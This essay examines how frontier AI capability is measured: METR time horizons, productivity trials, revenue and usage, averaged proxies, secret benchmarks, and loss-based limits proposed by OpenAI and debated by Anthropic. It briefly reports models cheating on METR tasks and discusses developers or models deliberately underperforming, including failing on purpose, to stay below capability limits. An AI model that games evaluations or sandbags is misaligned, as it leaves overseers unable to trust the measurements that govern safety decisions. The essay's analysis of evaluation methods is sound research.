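In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that we can usually tell from a score which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but benchmark scores, like IQs, don't support such comparisons. The value of a point also depends on the job. An autopilot that works 99% of the time is useless, while a machine that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be extraordinary.

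### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to give AI scores a real unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on it, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

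*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and a *β* of 1, the model should succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. If a user needs it to succeed 99% of the time, the longest task it can handle is just under ten minutes.

These numbers are close to real ones. In March 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to the website tokenfeed, and Naam gives about four hours for its 80% horizon. Lewis lists 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos because it was running out of long enough tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Benjamin Todd,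 who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but he extrapolated this from Anthropic's capability index.

The horizon is easier to grasp than a percentage, because people can picture a task that takes a day. But it varies enormously by type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for maths are similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of five hours could mean anything from two and a half to ten.

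Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the trend that made the measure famous as a doubling every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, but these doublings need not be equal advances.

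Lewis points out that if hours were units of capability, the minor upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426. He thinks the exponential growth may come from people more than from AI, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the times tables may need a hundred times as long as an adult to work out 7 × 8, but we wouldn't call the adult a hundred times as capable.

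He also points out that better performance can lower a model's measured horizon. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter. This happens because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

A developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it on similar tasks, most of which involve software and can be checked automatically. Lewis estimates that the horizon doubles with every 6-percentage-point rise in raw score, or about 14 more successes on a set of 228 tasks. A modest number of successes from luck or cheating would therefore look like a large improvement. METR reported in June 2025 that models were trying to cheat on its tasks.

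### Time saved, money and use

Speed-up in a trial also has a real unit, the time people save. It is closer to impact than a time horizon is, and it has grown much less. Lewis points out that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five hours, while the results of METR's trials of programmers went from a slowdown of roughly 20% to an uncertain speed-up of similar size.

The size of a speed-up, however, depends on what it is compared with. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, for example, had no group without AI. A company could get an impressive figure by choosing a weak comparison or a task that suits its model. Trials also don't measure what people do with the time they save, or whether anyone wanted the extra work.

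Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, whereas it is hard to know how to interpret an index of 300. Revenue also has the advantage that customers decide for themselves what a model is worth to them.

But revenue is also a proxy, and the total depends on how a company counts its sales. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that it was about $20 billion less. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes on $40 to the developer. Counting the sale in full records $100 of revenue, while counting only the developer's share records $40. OpenAI's higher figure was about 40% above the lower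 one, although its models had done the same work.

Revenue also doesn't count people who use AI for free. If a price war halves the price of a model and customers use twice as much of it, revenue stays the same while the model does twice the work. A developer can also raise revenue without improving anything, by selling below cost or investing in companies that spend the money on its products.

Measuring use avoids some of these problems. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. That is about $600,000 over a working year. But this measures cost, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. If managers began judging researchers by their AI use, researchers could easily leave agents running for no reason.

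OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the second answer implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far less than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although the companies and questions differ. People may answer more carefully when they have to consider a trade-off, but this one was hypothetical.

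### Averaging several measures

Since each measure errs in its own way, an average of several should be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose there are *k* proxies, each equal to the true quantity plus an error. All the errors have variance *σ²*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The error in the average then has a variance of

*σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ k)*

If the proxies' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging *k* proxies divides the error variance by *k*. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance never falls below *rσ²*, however many proxies we add.

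If a proxy's errors vary as much as the true quantity and are unrelated to it, the proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth. Averaging ten such proxies raises the correlation to 0.95 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.80 if the errors correlate with each other at 0.5. With that much overlap, averaging a thousand would raise it only to 0.82. Even when errors correlate at just 0.3, an average of twenty benchmarks tracks the truth only about as well as an average of three with independent errors.

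Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Lewis suspects that this apparent agreement comes from a shared error. Reasoning models appeared around the time researchers began building many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, on which such models do especially well. These newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the same improvement produces a larger jump in the score. Epoch's formula should correct for steepness, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. METR's measure has a similar changeover, from very short tasks to longer ones, close to where the growth speeds up.

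Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, and reasoning models may have been a real advance. Epoch AI later compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. But if Lewis is right about the shared error, those three together provide little more evidence than one would alone.

Combining measures of different kinds, such as an index, a randomised trial and companies' records of finished work, would help more. Each can have flaws that don't affect the others, such as a contaminated benchmark in the index or a badly chosen task in the trial. But all three share a bias, because nearly all the good data of each kind come from software.

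Combining measures can also limit the damage from gaming. If four measures are at 100 and a developer pushes the fifth to 150, the average rises to 110 while the median stays at 100.

### Secret and single-use tests

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, which removes an error that public benchmarks share. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because leading models run on their developers' computers and the tester has to send the questions there. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. This became widely known only around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024.

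Even on a perfectly secret test, a developer can get a high score by luck if it tries many versions of a model, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. If 20 versions would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, the highest scorer on a secret test of 500 questions will get about 54%. If the developer chooses that version and then runs it only once on a second secret test, its expected score is 50%.

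Single-use tests are expensive, and scores from different years are hard to compare unless some old questions stay in the new test. When questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. A tester can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside review by keeping a test secret while it is in use and publishing it afterwards.

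Realistic tests of AI research are especially hard to keep secret because they need a large codebase, data and records of past experiments. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, note that such material is either private to a company or public, in which case models may have trained on it. Questions about future events avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but the tester may have to wait months to mark them.

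### When a measure triggers a decision

The choice of measure matters most when a decision depends on it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Its logarithm, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

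In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, both measured on OpenAI's private code. This means the typical probability *p* rose from about 40% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted the second model's abilities from those two numbers.

The loss is measured in exact units, but the same drop matters more at some points on the scale than at others. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.6, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same drop removed a quarter. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

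Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls the loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

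| Model | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. It adds that developers split text differently and train on different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

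A developer normally wants a model to look as capable as possible, but a developer approaching a limit wants it to look weaker. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could very easily worsen the loss without weakening the model. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed practice environments have already contributed to some recent incidents.

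Kaplan would track the loss together with capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures can also be gamed, since a developer could skip practice for the tests in an index, or a model could fail on purpose. But a rule that applies when any one of several measures crosses its limit is harder to evade. Suppose each of four measures has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the rule will catch 97% of dangerous models but also flag 19% of safe ones. If all four measures miss the same kinds of danger, the rule will catch far fewer dangerous models.

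Measures close to real effects have another drawback: they arrive late. Toner and colleagues listed indicators of automated AI research after a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Benchmarks can give early warning because models acquire abilities before companies put those abilities to use, but benchmark scores reflect real work poorly. Records from inside companies reflect it much better but may show a change only after it has happened. The list includes the size of the tasks that researchers delegate, the gap between a company's internal and public models, and the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI. Another clue would be a company that stopped hiring junior engineers but kept hiring senior scientists.

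The workshop's report ranks research skills from engineering up through running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two. They suggest tracking how quickly models progress through the lower skills, since evidence about the highest ones may come only shortly before full automation. They also warn that new data may not settle the argument, because someone who expects rapid progress can call any obstacle temporary, and a sceptic can say that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones.

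Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote, in a comment quoted by Zvi, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on expectations leaves more time to prepare, but it means relying on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can't check as they could a test score.
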